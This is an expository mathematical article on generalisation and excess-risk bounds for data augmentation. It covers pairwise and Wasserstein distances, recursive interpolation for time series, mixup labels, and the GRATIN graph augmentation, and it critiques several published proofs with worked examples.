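The distance term comes from $u_1$ and $u_5$, which compare one model's expected losses on ordinary and transformed examples. For any model, $|\ell(f,Tz)-\ell(f,z)|\le L\|Tz-z\|$, and averaging over $z$ and $T$ gives the bound $L\Delta$.

The complexity term comes from $u_2$. Because $\hat f$ depends on the sample, the proof needs a bound that holds for every function in the class simultaneously, and the standard bound for the augmented loss does. That bound also contributes half of the deviation term. The other half comes from $u_4$, where McDiarmid's inequality is enough because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample.

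Finally, $u_3$ is at most zero because $\hat f$ has the lowest average augmented loss in the class, so $f^*$ cannot have a lower one. This is the only step that uses the fact that $\hat f$ was trained on augmented examples.

The limits on $u_2$ and $u_4$ each fail with probability at most $\delta/2$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{risk}(f^*)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+2L\Delta.$$

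With $L=2$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the distance term is 0.2. Increasing the number of examples $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the deviation term from 0.086 to 0.009 at 95 per cent confidence, but the distance term stays at 0.2 because it does not depend on $N$.

The factor of 2 in the distance term is sometimes necessary. Suppose that $L=2$, that every copy lies 0.1 from its original, and that the class contains two models with these losses on every example:

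| Model | Loss on originals | Loss on copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Augmented training picks B, whose excess risk of 0.39 is just below the distance term of 0.40. Here, moving from the original examples to the augmented copies raises A's loss by the full $L\Delta$ and lowers B's by the same amount.

The theorem of Aboussalah and colleagues has the deviation term above, but their proof ends with the much larger term that Abbahaddou and colleagues use, which is 0.47 for 1,000 examples. The larger term goes with the empirical complexity, which both papers define, but even then a more careful calculation gives about 0.18. Both proofs also let the limits on $u_2$ and $u_4$ fail with probability $\delta$ each, yet state a total failure probability of $\delta$. This error is harmless because the larger term is loose enough to cover it.

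For graphs, the distance could be the number of entries that change in the adjacency matrix, the table showing which nodes share an edge. Abbahaddou and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any norm, provided $L$ is defined with the same norm. The choice of norm may change the value of $L\Delta$.

### The generalisation gap needs the distance only once

The proof for the generalisation gap is shorter. The training data now consist of augmented copies, so the loss to subtract from the risk is $\overline{\text{train}}(f)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

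$$\text{risk}(f)-\overline{\text{train}}(f)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}+L\Delta.$$

The bound on the gap contains only $u_1$ and $u_2$, because the gap does not depend on the best model $f^*$. With 1,000 examples, a complexity of 0.05, $L=2$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the gap is at most $0.10+0.04+0.10=0.24$, while the excess risk is at most $0.10+0.09+0.20=0.39$. In the example with two models, B has a gap of $0.69-0.49=0.20$, which equals $L\Delta$ in that example.

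The distance appears in this bound only because the training loss is computed on the augmented copies. A developer could instead measure the final model's loss on the original examples. The standard bound would then apply with no distance term, because it holds for every model in the class, but it would contain the complexity of the ordinary losses. A bound that combines the loss on the originals with the complexity of the augmented losses includes the distance twice, once for new data and once for the sample.

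### Recursive interpolation

The augmentation that Aboussalah and colleagues designed, the Recursive Interpolation Method (RIM), is simple enough to work out $\Delta$ by hand. A time series is a list of values $x_0,\dots,x_d$ with a label. RIM keeps the label and the first value, and replaces each later value with a mixture of itself and the *augmented* value before it:

$$x'_0=x_0,\qquad x'_n=(1-\lambda_n)\,x_n+\lambda_n\,x'_{n-1}.$$

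The $\lambda_n$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with a uniform distribution in the main experiments.

Take the series $(10,14,20)$ and suppose the draws are $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.25$.

- The second value becomes $0.5\times14+0.5\times10=12$.
- The third becomes $0.75\times20+0.25\times12=18$.

The copy is $(10,12,18)$, at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{4+4}\approx2.8$ from the original. Its third value is $0.75\times20+0.125\times14+0.125\times10$, a weighted average of the current and earlier values of the original series. RIM is therefore a form of exponential smoothing with random weights. Its copies lag behind the original and have lower peaks.

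How far a value can move follows from the recursion. The shift at step $n$ is at most $\lambda_n$ times the sum of the latest step in the series and the previous shift. Let $e$ be the mean of the $\lambda_n$ and $m'$ the largest step between neighbouring values. Applying the argument repeatedly and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E\,|x'_n-x_n|\le\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\,n-k+1}|x_k-x_{k-1}|\le\min\Big\{\frac{e}{1-e}\,m',\;n\,e\,m'\Big\}.$$

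For uniform draws, $e$ is one half and the first limit is $m'$, so on average no value moves further than the largest step in the series. In the example, the second value moves by 2 on average and the third by 4, while the largest step is 6.

Aboussalah and colleagues, however, bound the distance in their main theorem by the cruder limit $2mde$, where $m$ is the largest absolute value in the data. For the three-point series this is $2\times20\times2\times0.5=40$, although the shifts add up to 6 on average. Adding 1,000 to every value would raise the limit to 2,040 but leave the true distance at 6, because the copies would move up by the same amount. The limit based on steps is much tighter for a series with large values and small steps, such as a share price.

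Computing the bound also requires a value for $L$. For a network that ends in a sigmoid and uses the cross-entropy loss, $L$ is at most the largest gradient of the network's score (the number that goes into the sigmoid) with respect to the input. Aboussalah and colleagues give a second theorem that replaces $L\Delta$ with this gradient multiplied by terms that measure how fast a copy changes as the $\lambda_n$ increase from zero. They derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero and leave out the remainder, so it is an approximation for small $\lambda_n$ and not a proven bound when the $\lambda_n$ are drawn uniformly up to 1.

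### Results with recursive interpolation

Aboussalah and colleagues compared RIM against no augmentation and against TimeGAN, a generative network that learns to produce new series, on four binary classification tasks with small training sets. For two tasks, they simulated the series from differential equations. The third task was to predict from radio signals between sensors whether a person walking through an office would change rooms. The fourth was to detect an engine fault from noise, with 100 series for training and 100 for testing. A small convolutional network was more accurate with RIM than without it on all four tasks. RIM also matched or beat TimeGAN, which took three to six hours to train.

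They report numbers for a range of hyperparameter settings on three problems: the indoor-movement task, forecasting of air quality, and share trading by a reinforcement-learning agent. Averaged over the settings, the results are:

| Problem | Measure | No augmentation | RIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor movement, 9 settings | Accuracy | 65% | 71% |
| Air quality, 8 settings | Mean squared error | 5.55 | 5.43 |
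| Air quality, 8 settings | Accuracy on up or down | 52% | 63% |
| Share portfolio, 20 settings each | Cumulative return | 1.154 | 1.156 |

On indoor movement, the gain ranged from nothing to 12 percentage points, depending on the size of the network. RIM lowered the test loss in all nine settings, but the loss still lay between 0.86 and 3.30. A model that always gives each class a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so even the networks trained with RIM must often have given the wrong class a high probability. For air quality, the task was to predict the next hour's carbon monoxide level. The squared error fell by only about 2 per cent, though the network became much better at predicting whether the level would rise or fall. RIM made almost no difference in the portfolio problem.

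RIM also helped when the $\lambda_n$ came from three different beta distributions. One of these has a mean of $2/7$, which lowers the limit on the average shift from $m'$ to $0.4m'$. These experiments are good evidence that RIM is useful with little data, but they don't test the bound. They include no estimates of $L$, $\Delta$ or the complexity, and they use the cross-entropy loss, which can exceed 1, whereas the theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1.

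### The second inequality

Both papers add an inequality that compares the complexity with and without augmentation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+L\max_i\,\mathbb E_T\|Tz_i-z_i\|.$$

The proof starts by fixing the random signs. Replacing ordinary losses with augmented losses then raises the largest signed average in the class by at most the largest change in any single model's signed average. That change is at most the average of $|\bar\ell(f,z_i)-\ell(f,z_i)|$ over the examples, and each difference is at most $L$ times the expected distance that the example moves. The average distance over the sample could therefore replace the maximum, which matters if a few examples move much further than the rest.

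Aboussalah and colleagues conclude that when the distance is small, their method "decreases the Rademacher complexity". The inequality doesn't support this, because it only limits how much the complexity can rise. In the earlier example of a single photograph and its mirror image, the complexity rose from 0 to 0.25.

The proof also works with the two kinds of loss exchanged. Averaged over samples, this gives

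$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+L\Delta.$$

So the complexity cannot *fall* by more than $L\Delta$ either, and a large fall is possible only if the copies are far from the originals. Averaging over cyclic shifts in 64 dimensions could lower the complexity so much because a random shift moves a standard Gaussian vector by about 11 on average.

Substituting the papers' second inequality into the bound on the excess risk removes the augmented complexity. If all examples move by about the same distance, the result is

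$$\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{risk}(f^*)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+4L\Delta.$$

With 1,000 examples, an original complexity of 0.05 and $L=2$, the right-hand side is 0.19 for $\Delta=0$, 0.27 for $\Delta=0.01$ and 0.59 for $\Delta=0.05$. The right-hand side is smallest when every copy equals its original, which means no augmentation.

Calculating the augmented complexity directly, without the second inequality, does not avoid this. That inequality with the losses exchanged implies that $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)+2L\Delta$ is never less than $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)$, so the distance term is at least as large as any fall in complexity. The bound for augmented training is therefore never lower than the standard bound for ordinary training, whatever the augmentation or the class of models.

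The bound on the gap is less restrictive because it contains the distance only once. It is lower with augmentation if the complexity falls by more than $L\Delta/2$, which can happen. However, a smaller gap does not help if the training loss rises by more than the gap shrinks.

### What would make the bound favour augmentation

To favour augmentation, the excess-risk bound must use a distance that can be small even when individual copies move far, and must keep the gain from averaging. The earlier theorem of Chen and colleagues does both. It replaces $\Delta$ with a Wasserstein distance $W$, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn the distribution of the originals into that of the transformed examples. Flipping every photograph barely changes the distribution, so $W$ is small, even though a photograph can be far from its mirror image.

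The gain from averaging comes from Jensen's inequality, as in the case of exact invariance. Let $J\ge0$ be the amount by which the complexity is lower when one model has to fit the signs on average over all transformations than when a different model can be chosen for each. Then

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\bar\ell\circ\mathcal F)\le\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+LW-J.$$

Putting this into the excess-risk bound, with $W$ instead of $\Delta$, changes the standard bound by $4LW-2J$, so augmentation lowers the bound if $J$ is greater than $2LW$. For example, with $J=0.10$ and $LW=0.02$, the bound falls by 0.12. For the cyclic shifts, $W$ is zero, so any gain from averaging lowers the bound.

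The papers on time series and graphs leave out $J$, but including it would not satisfy the condition for a tighter bound, because $J$ can never exceed $2L\Delta$ with the pairwise distance. Chen and colleagues give no general formula for the size of $J$, and say only that their theorem may give a tighter bound when the distance is small.

Aboussalah and colleagues have another theorem that RIM reduces the variance of the fitted parameters in large samples. This could in principle supply the missing gain, but the proof assumes that the possible series divide into separate sets, each containing all the copies of its members. RIM does not satisfy this assumption. The series $(10,14,20)$ and $(10,14,21)$ can both produce the copy $(10,12,18)$, the second with $\lambda_1=1/2$ and $\lambda_2=1/3$, yet RIM can never turn the first into a series that ends in 21. The proof also assumes that the expected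 loss is the same on copies and originals, which would make the bound's distance term unnecessary but is not true in general for smoothed series.

For large samples, Chen and colleagues also compare the errors of the fitted parameters. Without exact invariance, augmentation adds a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows, while the variance it removes is proportional to $1/N$. Suppose the task is to estimate the means of two independent variables, each with variance 1, and the augmentation swaps the variables with probability one half. Augmented training then estimates both means by the average of the two sample means. If the true means differ by 0.2, the squared error per variable is $1/(2N)+0.01$, compared with $1/N$ for ordinary training. Augmentation therefore reduces the error with fewer than 50 examples and increases it with more than 50.

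## Distance between pairs, distance between distributions, and changed labels

A Wasserstein distance can replace the pairwise distance because the two differences behind the distance term, $u_1$ and $u_5$, depend only on a model's expected losses on ordinary and transformed data, not on how far any single example moves. Let

$$\Gamma=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\overline{\text{risk}}(f)-\text{risk}(f)\big|$$

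be the largest difference between these two expected losses for any model in the class. Then $u_1+u_5\le2\Gamma$, so the excess-risk bound holds with $2\Gamma$ as its last term. The proofs by Chen and colleagues and by Abbahaddou and colleagues both reach $2\Gamma$ before any distance appears. The distances come in one step later, as upper limits on $\Gamma$:

$$\Gamma\le LW\le L\Delta.$$

To see why, consider a *coupling*, which is a way of pairing original examples with transformed ones so that each side of the pairs keeps its own distribution. For any coupling of an original $z$ with a transformed example $z'$,

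$$\big|\mathbb E\,\ell(f,z')-\mathbb E\,\ell(f,z)\big|\le L\,\mathbb E\|z'-z\|.$$

The left side depends only on the two distributions, so it is the same for every coupling. The best limit therefore comes from the coupling with the smallest average distance, and that distance is $W$. Pairing each example with its own copy is a coupling with average distance $\Delta$, so $W$ can't exceed $\Delta$.

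### A sign flip and a mirrored photograph

Let $x$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the augmentation change its sign with probability one half. Half of the copies stay where they are and the others move a distance of 2, so the pairwise distance is 1. But the copies are also 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the distribution is unchanged and the Wasserstein distance is 0.

If the original variable is not symmetric, $W$ grows with the asymmetry while $\Delta$ stays at 1. A loss between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/2$ on these two points, which gives the following distance terms for the excess risk:

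| Probability that $x=1$ | $\Delta$ | $W$ | $2L\Delta$ | $2LW$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The pairwise version is useless in all three rows, since an excess risk can never be above 1.

Similarly, if mirroring a photograph turns a cat to face right, a coupling can match the mirrored picture with an ordinary photograph of a right-facing cat instead of with its own distant original. If the two directions are equally common, the matching is perfect and mirroring adds nothing to the bound.

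The distance also depends on whether one averages before or after computing it. Chen and colleagues compute a Wasserstein distance for each transformation and then take the mean. Suppose $x$ has a standard normal distribution and the augmentation raises or lowers it by 0.1, with equal probability. Each shift alone moves the whole distribution by 0.1, so the mean distance is 0.1, the same as the pairwise distance. If the copies are pooled first, the two shifts only spread the distribution out a little, and its distance from the original is about 0.004. The derivation of $2\Gamma$ requires only this smaller distance.

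Even $LW$ may overestimate $\Gamma$, because it is the largest difference in expectation for any $L$-Lipschitz function, and the losses of a given class of models are usually only a small subset of these functions. For example, if every model in the class first converts photographs to greyscale, a change of colour that preserves the grey values leaves $\Gamma$ at 0, whatever $W$ is.

The pairwise distance has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it by averaging over the training set. $W$ is harder to estimate because it is a distance between two unknown distributions. For data that fill $d$ dimensions, the error of the usual estimate from $N$ examples shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, so with $d=20$, halving the error takes about a million times as many examples. The argument for mirror flips relies on knowledge of cats and cameras, not on a measurement.

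### Approximate invariance

Chen and colleagues call an augmentation approximately invariant if it changes the data distribution only a little, and they work out what happens to estimates in that case. Their most general result concerns any estimator $\hat\theta$, meaning any rule that computes a number from the data. The augmented version $\hat\theta_G$ applies the rule to every transformed copy of the dataset and averages the answers. Let $\omega$ be the mean Wasserstein distance between the distributions of $\hat\theta$ on transformed and on original data. Averaging then shifts the expected value of the estimate by at most $\omega$, and the change in mean squared error lies in the range

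$$-V\pm\omega\,(\omega+2b+4m),$$

where $V$ is the average variance of the estimate over the transformations, $b$ is the size of the original estimator's bias and $m$ is its largest absolute value. So averaging removes variance $V$ and may add an error that depends on how far the invariance is from exact. If $V$ is larger than that allowance, augmentation is certain to help. No Lipschitz constant appears, because $\omega$ compares the estimates themselves and not the data.

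The sign variable shows how conservative the allowance is. Suppose we estimate its mean, which is 0.1, from 25 draws, and the group flips the signs of all draws at once. Without augmentation, the estimate is the sample mean, with a squared error of 0.0396. Averaging over the flip always gives 0, with a squared error of 0.01, so augmentation lowers the error by about 0.03. In the formula, $V$ is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.41, so the formula can't determine whether augmentation raises or lowers the error. With 25 draws, augmentation helps whenever the true mean is between −0.196 and 0.196, but the formula proves this only between about −0.01 and 0.01.

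Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, where the gap between theory and practice is far wider. The bound multiplies the distance by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{md}$, for $m$ hidden units and $d$ input dimensions. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, a mirror flip, an optimisation error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires more than a billion hidden units, even if the classes are as well separated as its margin condition allows. The factor is then about 500,000. The images have length 1 in this theorem, so a distance of two millionths is enough to make the bound vacuous. The factor is so large because the proof adds up the sensitivities of all the hidden units as if none of them cancelled out.

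### When a copy needs a different label

The theorem for two-layer networks uses a *class-conditional* distance, which compares originals and copies within each class and then averages over the classes. The sign variable shows why this is necessary. If the label is the sign of $x$, and the augmentation flips $x$ but keeps the label, every flipped copy has the wrong label even though the distribution of the inputs still doesn't change. The distance within each class is 1, as large as the pairwise distance. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) also uses class-conditional distances for synthetic data, and its bound on the difference in risk is proportional to the strength of the augmentation.

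Another way to account for wrong labels is to count them. Suppose every input has one true label. Let $x'$ be the copy of $x$, let $y'$ be the true label of $x'$, and let $q$ be the probability that $y'$ differs from the label $y$ that the copy inherits. Adding and subtracting the loss with the true label gives

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(f,(x',y))-\mathbb E\,\ell(f,(x,y))=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f,(x',y))-\ell(f,(x',y'))\big]+\big[\mathbb E\,\ell(f,(x',y'))-\mathbb E\,\ell(f,(x,y))\big].$$

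The first bracket is zero unless the label is wrong, and a wrong label can change the loss by at most 1, so this part is at most $q$. The last bracket compares originals with correctly labelled copies and is at most $LW'$, where $W'$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. (A difference in label counts as a distance of $1/L$ in $W'$, because it can change the loss by 1 at most.) Therefore

$$\Gamma\le q+LW'.$$

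If a fraction $q$ of copies have the wrong label, the excess-risk bound rises by $2q$ and the bound on the generalisation gap rises by $q$. For example, if 3 per cent of copies have the wrong label, the excess-risk bound rises by 0.06, however many examples there are.

The limit of $q$ is a special case of an inequality that *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) applies to synthetic examples. For losses between 0 and $M$, the expected losses under two distributions differ by at most $M$ times the *total variation* between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This inequality needs neither a metric nor a Lipschitz constant. Total variation suits labels, which are either right or wrong, but it is a poor measure for inputs. Adding a thousandth of a grey level to every pixel of a set of digital photographs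 produces values that no original contains, so the total variation between the original and altered distributions is 1, the maximum.

The $2q$ term in the excess-risk bound can be exact. Consider images of the digits 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9, all equally common, and an augmentation that turns each image upside down with probability one half. Assume that 0, 1 and 8 look the same upside down and that 6 and 9 turn into each other exactly. Only the turned 6s and 9s have wrong labels, so $q=0.4\times0.5=0.2$, while $W'$ is 0.

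| Model | Error on originals | Error on augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every digit correctly | 0 | 0.2 |
| Confuses 6 with 9 and 9 with 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Nothing in augmented training favours the correct model, and if training produces the other one, the excess risk is $2q = 0.4$.

Wrong labels do much less damage when they are random. With two classes and a fraction $q$ of labels switched regardless of the input, a model with error rate $r$ has an error rate of $q+(1-2q)r$ on the noisy data. For $q=0.1$, models with error rates of 0.05 and 0.20 have error rates of 0.14 and 0.26 on the noisy data. The better model still has the lower error rate, and training will find it with enough data.

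A short distance guarantees that few labels change if the originals are far enough from inputs with a different label. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) separates errors due to wrong labels from errors that occur when augmentation pushes an input across a classifier's decision boundary. If the boundary is at a distance $r$, Markov's inequality limits the probability of crossing it to $\Delta/r$. The same reasoning applies to the true boundary between classes. If every original is at least 0.5 from the nearest input with a different label and $\Delta$ is 0.05, at most 10 per cent of the copies need a new label. A long distance does not mean that many labels change, as mirror flips move images a long way and hardly ever change what they show.

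This also exposes a gap in Abbahaddou and colleagues' theorem for graphs, which allows an augmentation to change the label even though the distance in its bound is only between graphs. An augmentation that left every graph unchanged but switched its label would have a distance of 0, and training on its output could produce a model that is always wrong. The theorem needs either an assumption that labels stay the same or a term such as $q$.

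### Mixup's interpolated labels

Mixup, which *mixup* (2017) introduced, changes labels on purpose. It mixes two training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=(1-\lambda)x_i+\lambda x_j,\qquad\tilde y=(1-\lambda)y_i+\lambda y_j.$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, a cat and a dog become a double exposure with the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".

Mixing an original with $x_j$ breaks the assumption that each original has its own independent set of copies, since $x_j$ is also a training example. But one can split the sample into $N/2$ pairs that share no examples, so the mixtures from different pairs are independent. Averaging over all such splits gives the usual bound with $N/2$ in place of $N$.

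The labels are less of a problem than they look, provided that the loss is linear in the label. One minus the probability that the model gives to the label is such a loss. The loss on the mixture is then the same as if it had the label $y_i$ with probability $1-\lambda$ and $y_j$ with probability $\lambda$. A coupling can match the mixture with $x_i$ when it has the label $y_i$ and with $x_j$ when it has the label $y_j$. The labels then always agree, and

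$$\Gamma\le2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,L\,D_2,$$

where $D_2$ is the average distance between two randomly chosen examples. At $\lambda=1$ each example simply turns into its partner. The pairwise distance is at its largest, but the limit is 0, as it should be, because the data have the same distribution as before.

*Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for small $\lambda$. It combines Mixup with models that average their outputs over a small neighbourhood of the input. Its excess-risk bound has two extra terms, one proportional to $\lambda$ and the other to the width of the neighbourhood. For these terms to be negligible in large samples, both quantities must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Mixup normally draws $\lambda$ from a beta distribution with a parameter $\alpha$, and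 at $\alpha=1$ the smaller of the two weights averages 0.25. Ordinary Mixup is therefore far outside the range in which the theorem guarantees no loss, yet it often improves accuracy. In the experiments of *mixup*, a larger $\alpha$ raised the training error on real examples and reduced the generalisation gap. The rise was significant on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but on CIFAR-10 the training error could stay very low even when the network was trained only on averages of pairs.

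None of this requires the mixed label to be correct. Suppose three classes lie along a line, with dogs near 0, foxes near 0.5 and cats near 1. The midpoint between a dog and a cat is a fox, but Mixup labels it half dog and half cat. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) proves that some mixtures have wrong labels unless the true probability of every class is a linear function of the input. Networks tend to learn clean patterns before they fit noisy labels, so Mixup may help early in training and do harm later. A bound that holds for every model in the class can't reflect this change because it doesn't depend on training time.

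In *WeMix*, Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020) measure the change in labels by its maximum, $\delta_y=\max\|\tilde y-y\|$. Under a condition that ensures the loss curves upwards around its minimum, they derive upper bounds on the excess risk of order $\delta_y^2$ for training on augmented data and $\kappa\ln N/N$ for training on the $N$ originals, where $\kappa$ measures how difficult the optimisation is. Ignoring constants and a common factor, with $\kappa=100$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is lower for the originals once $\delta_y$ exceeds about 0.15. Mixup with weights up to one half has $\delta_y\approx0.71$, so this comparison would rule out a method that works well in practice. However, comparing upper bounds does not establish which actual risk is lower, and the maximum does not reflect how rare the largest label changes are. Xu and colleagues also assume that mixing labels leaves the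 distribution of inputs unchanged, which is hard to accept when the inputs are blends of two images. One of their remedies, training on augmented data first and then finishing on the originals, does not depend on these details.

### The choice of metric

Every distance so far, like the Lipschitz constant, depends on the choice of metric. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an augmentation might have $\Delta=0.05$ with $L=2$. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same augmentation has $\Delta=12.75$ and $L=2/255$, so $L\Delta$ is still 0.1. Rescaling the data therefore can't improve the bound, and a distance is hard to interpret without the Lipschitz constant for the same metric.

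Restricting the class of models to reduce $L$ also has a drawback. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) points out that a smaller Lipschitz constant raises the approximation error, because very smooth models may not be able to fit the true function. The bound may therefore be U-shaped in $L$.

Switching to a different norm has a less uniform effect than rescaling. Take a linear predictor on 784 pixels with a weight of $1/28$ on each, and compare two augmentations. The entries in the first three rows are the Lipschitz constant times the distance:

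| Norm | Lipschitz constant | All pixels brighter by 0.01 | One pixel brighter by 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1/28 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Largest change in a pixel | 28 | 0.28 | 7.84 |
| *Actual change in the prediction* | | 0.28 | 0.01 |

All three norms give valid limits. For this predictor, the limit from the sum of absolute changes is exact in both cases, while the limit from the largest change is 784 times too high in the single-pixel case. The ranking would reverse for a predictor that relied on one pixel. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on how well the norm fits the model and the augmentation.

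Distances between graphs are harder to define because a graph's nodes have no natural order. Three nodes in a row have one adjacency matrix if the middle node is number 2 and another if it is number 1, and the two matrices differ in four entries although the graph is the same. A sensible distance therefore requires matching the nodes of the two graphs as well as possible, and two graphs with ten nodes each can be matched in about 3.6 million ways. When an augmentation only deletes a few edges, the matching is already known and the pairwise distance is easy to compute. For a newly generated graph, or for a Wasserstein distance between collections of graphs, the matching has to be found.

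The network's architecture also affects the Lipschitz constant. Abbahaddou and colleagues compare a graph isomorphism network, which sums the features of neighbouring nodes, with a graph convolutional network, which also scales them by the number of neighbours. The sum multiplies a change in the adjacency matrix by at most 1. With scaling, the upper limit on this factor depends on the size of the graphs and the smallest number of neighbours. It is about 36 for graphs with 20 nodes, at least two neighbours per node and matrices of norm up to 5. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the scaled network is more sensitive.

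Measuring distance between representations avoids the matching problem, because a graph network turns each graph into a vector that does not depend on the order of the nodes. The bound then needs only the Lipschitz constant of the layers above the representation. If the lower layers have constant $L_1$ and the upper layers, including the loss, have constant $L_2$, then

$$L_2\,\mathbb E\|h(Tx)-h(x)\|\le L_2L_1\,\mathbb E\|Tx-x\|,$$

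where $h(x)$ is the representation of $x$. The left side can be far smaller. If the lower layers already give a photograph and its mirror image the same vector, it is 0 even for the pairwise distance.

However, the rescaling problem also occurs inside the network. Dividing every representation by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 gives the same predictions. The distance between representations falls to a tenth, $L_2$ becomes ten times as large, and the bound does not change.

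## Augmenting in a network's hidden layer

Abbahaddou and colleagues use their theorem to design an augmentation that works on representations instead of graphs. This avoids choosing a graph metric and matching nodes. It also handles a graph's structure and its node features together, because a representation reflects both.

The GRATIN method creates new vectors rather than new graphs. Abbahaddou, Malliaros and colleagues (2024) originally called it GMM-GDA in *Gaussian Mixture Models Based Augmentation Enhances GNN Generalization*.

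### How GRATIN works

A graph network gives every node a vector and updates it, layer by layer, from the vectors of the neighbouring nodes. A *readout*, such as a sum over all nodes, turns the results into one vector for the whole graph. A final linear layer converts this vector into class probabilities. GRATIN trains the final layer a second time:

1. Train the whole network on the training graphs in the usual way, for 300 passes through the data.
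2. Compute the readout vector of each training graph. The networks in the experiments have 32 hidden dimensions.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class.
4. Draw one new vector per training graph from these mixtures, and label it with the class of the mixture it came from.
5. Retrain the final layer for 100 passes on the original and the new vectors together.

At test time, a graph goes through the hidden layers from step 1 and the final layer from step 5.

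A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of $K$ Gaussian densities. To draw from it, one picks a Gaussian with probability equal to its weight and then draws a vector from that Gaussian. GRATIN fits the mixture with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each training vector came from each Gaussian. The second recomputes every Gaussian's weight, mean and covariance, using these probabilities as weights on the training vectors.

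For example, suppose the representations of a class are the single numbers 0, 1, 9 and 10. With $K=2$, EM fits two Gaussians with means 0.5 and 9.5, each with weight one half and standard deviation 0.5. A draw from the mixture might be 0.8 or 9.3.

The method adds little computing time. On IMDB-BIN, a set of 1,000 small social networks, it raised the total time for augmentation and training from 766 to 777 seconds. GeoMix, which interpolates between pairs of graphs, took 2,344 seconds just to generate its graphs.

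Abbahaddou and colleagues used between 2 and 50 Gaussians per class, depending on the dataset and the network. For one of the networks on IMDB-BIN, they used 50 Gaussians and had about 400 training graphs per class, so each Gaussian was fitted to about eight graphs. Eight vectors can vary around their mean in at most seven independent directions out of 32, so the mixture stays close to small groups of training graphs.

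### A bound on the distance that is too weak to use

To justify the Gaussian mixture, Abbahaddou and colleagues bound the expected distance between a training vector $h$ and a sampled vector $\tilde h$. Let $\delta$ be the distribution that gives equal probability to every training vector, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the samples. The bound is

$$\mathbb E\|h-\tilde h\|\le\sqrt2\,\sup\|h-\tilde h\|\,\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,Q)}+\sqrt2\Big).$$

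KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the training vectors. A flexible model such as a Gaussian mixture is supposed to make the divergence small, which in turn makes the distance small.

However, the divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least twice the largest distance for every choice of $Q$. An average distance can't exceed the largest distance, so the bound is weaker than this trivial one.

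It also doesn't apply to Gaussian mixtures. In the conference paper, $Q$ may only produce vectors that are already in the training set. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), allows $Q$ to produce any vector, but then both factors on the right are infinite for a Gaussian mixture. The divergence is infinite because a continuous distribution gives each training vector probability zero. The largest distance is infinite because a Gaussian can produce vectors arbitrarily far away, although Abbahaddou argues that its rapidly falling density keeps this distance under control.

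The proof also relies on a false inequality, $ab\le\tfrac12(a-b)^2$ for all positive numbers, which for $a=b=1$ would mean $1\le0$. The valid inequality has $a^2+b^2$ in place of $(a-b)^2$. The thesis repeats the mistake. The proposition is still true, but only because it is weaker than the trivial bound.

### Why a better fit does not bring the samples closer

GRATIN's deeper problem is that it draws the new vectors independently of the originals. A cropped photograph shows the same scene as the original, but a GRATIN sample shares only its class with the training graph it accompanies. The pairwise distance is therefore the typical distance between two members of a class, even if the mixture fits perfectly.

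For independent vectors with the same mean and covariance, the mean squared distance is $2V$, where $V$ is the variance summed over all dimensions. Each EM update leaves the mixture with exactly the mean and covariance of the training vectors. The mean squared distance is thus $2V$ for any number of Gaussians. The ordinary mean distance can change, but not by much, as the class with the values 0, 1, 9 and 10 shows:

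| | One Gaussian | Two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square distance | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Pairwise distance | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Wasserstein distance from the training values | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Two Gaussians fit this class far better than one, and the Wasserstein distance falls by a factor of eight. The pairwise distance hardly changes, because the original and the sample come from different clusters half of the time.

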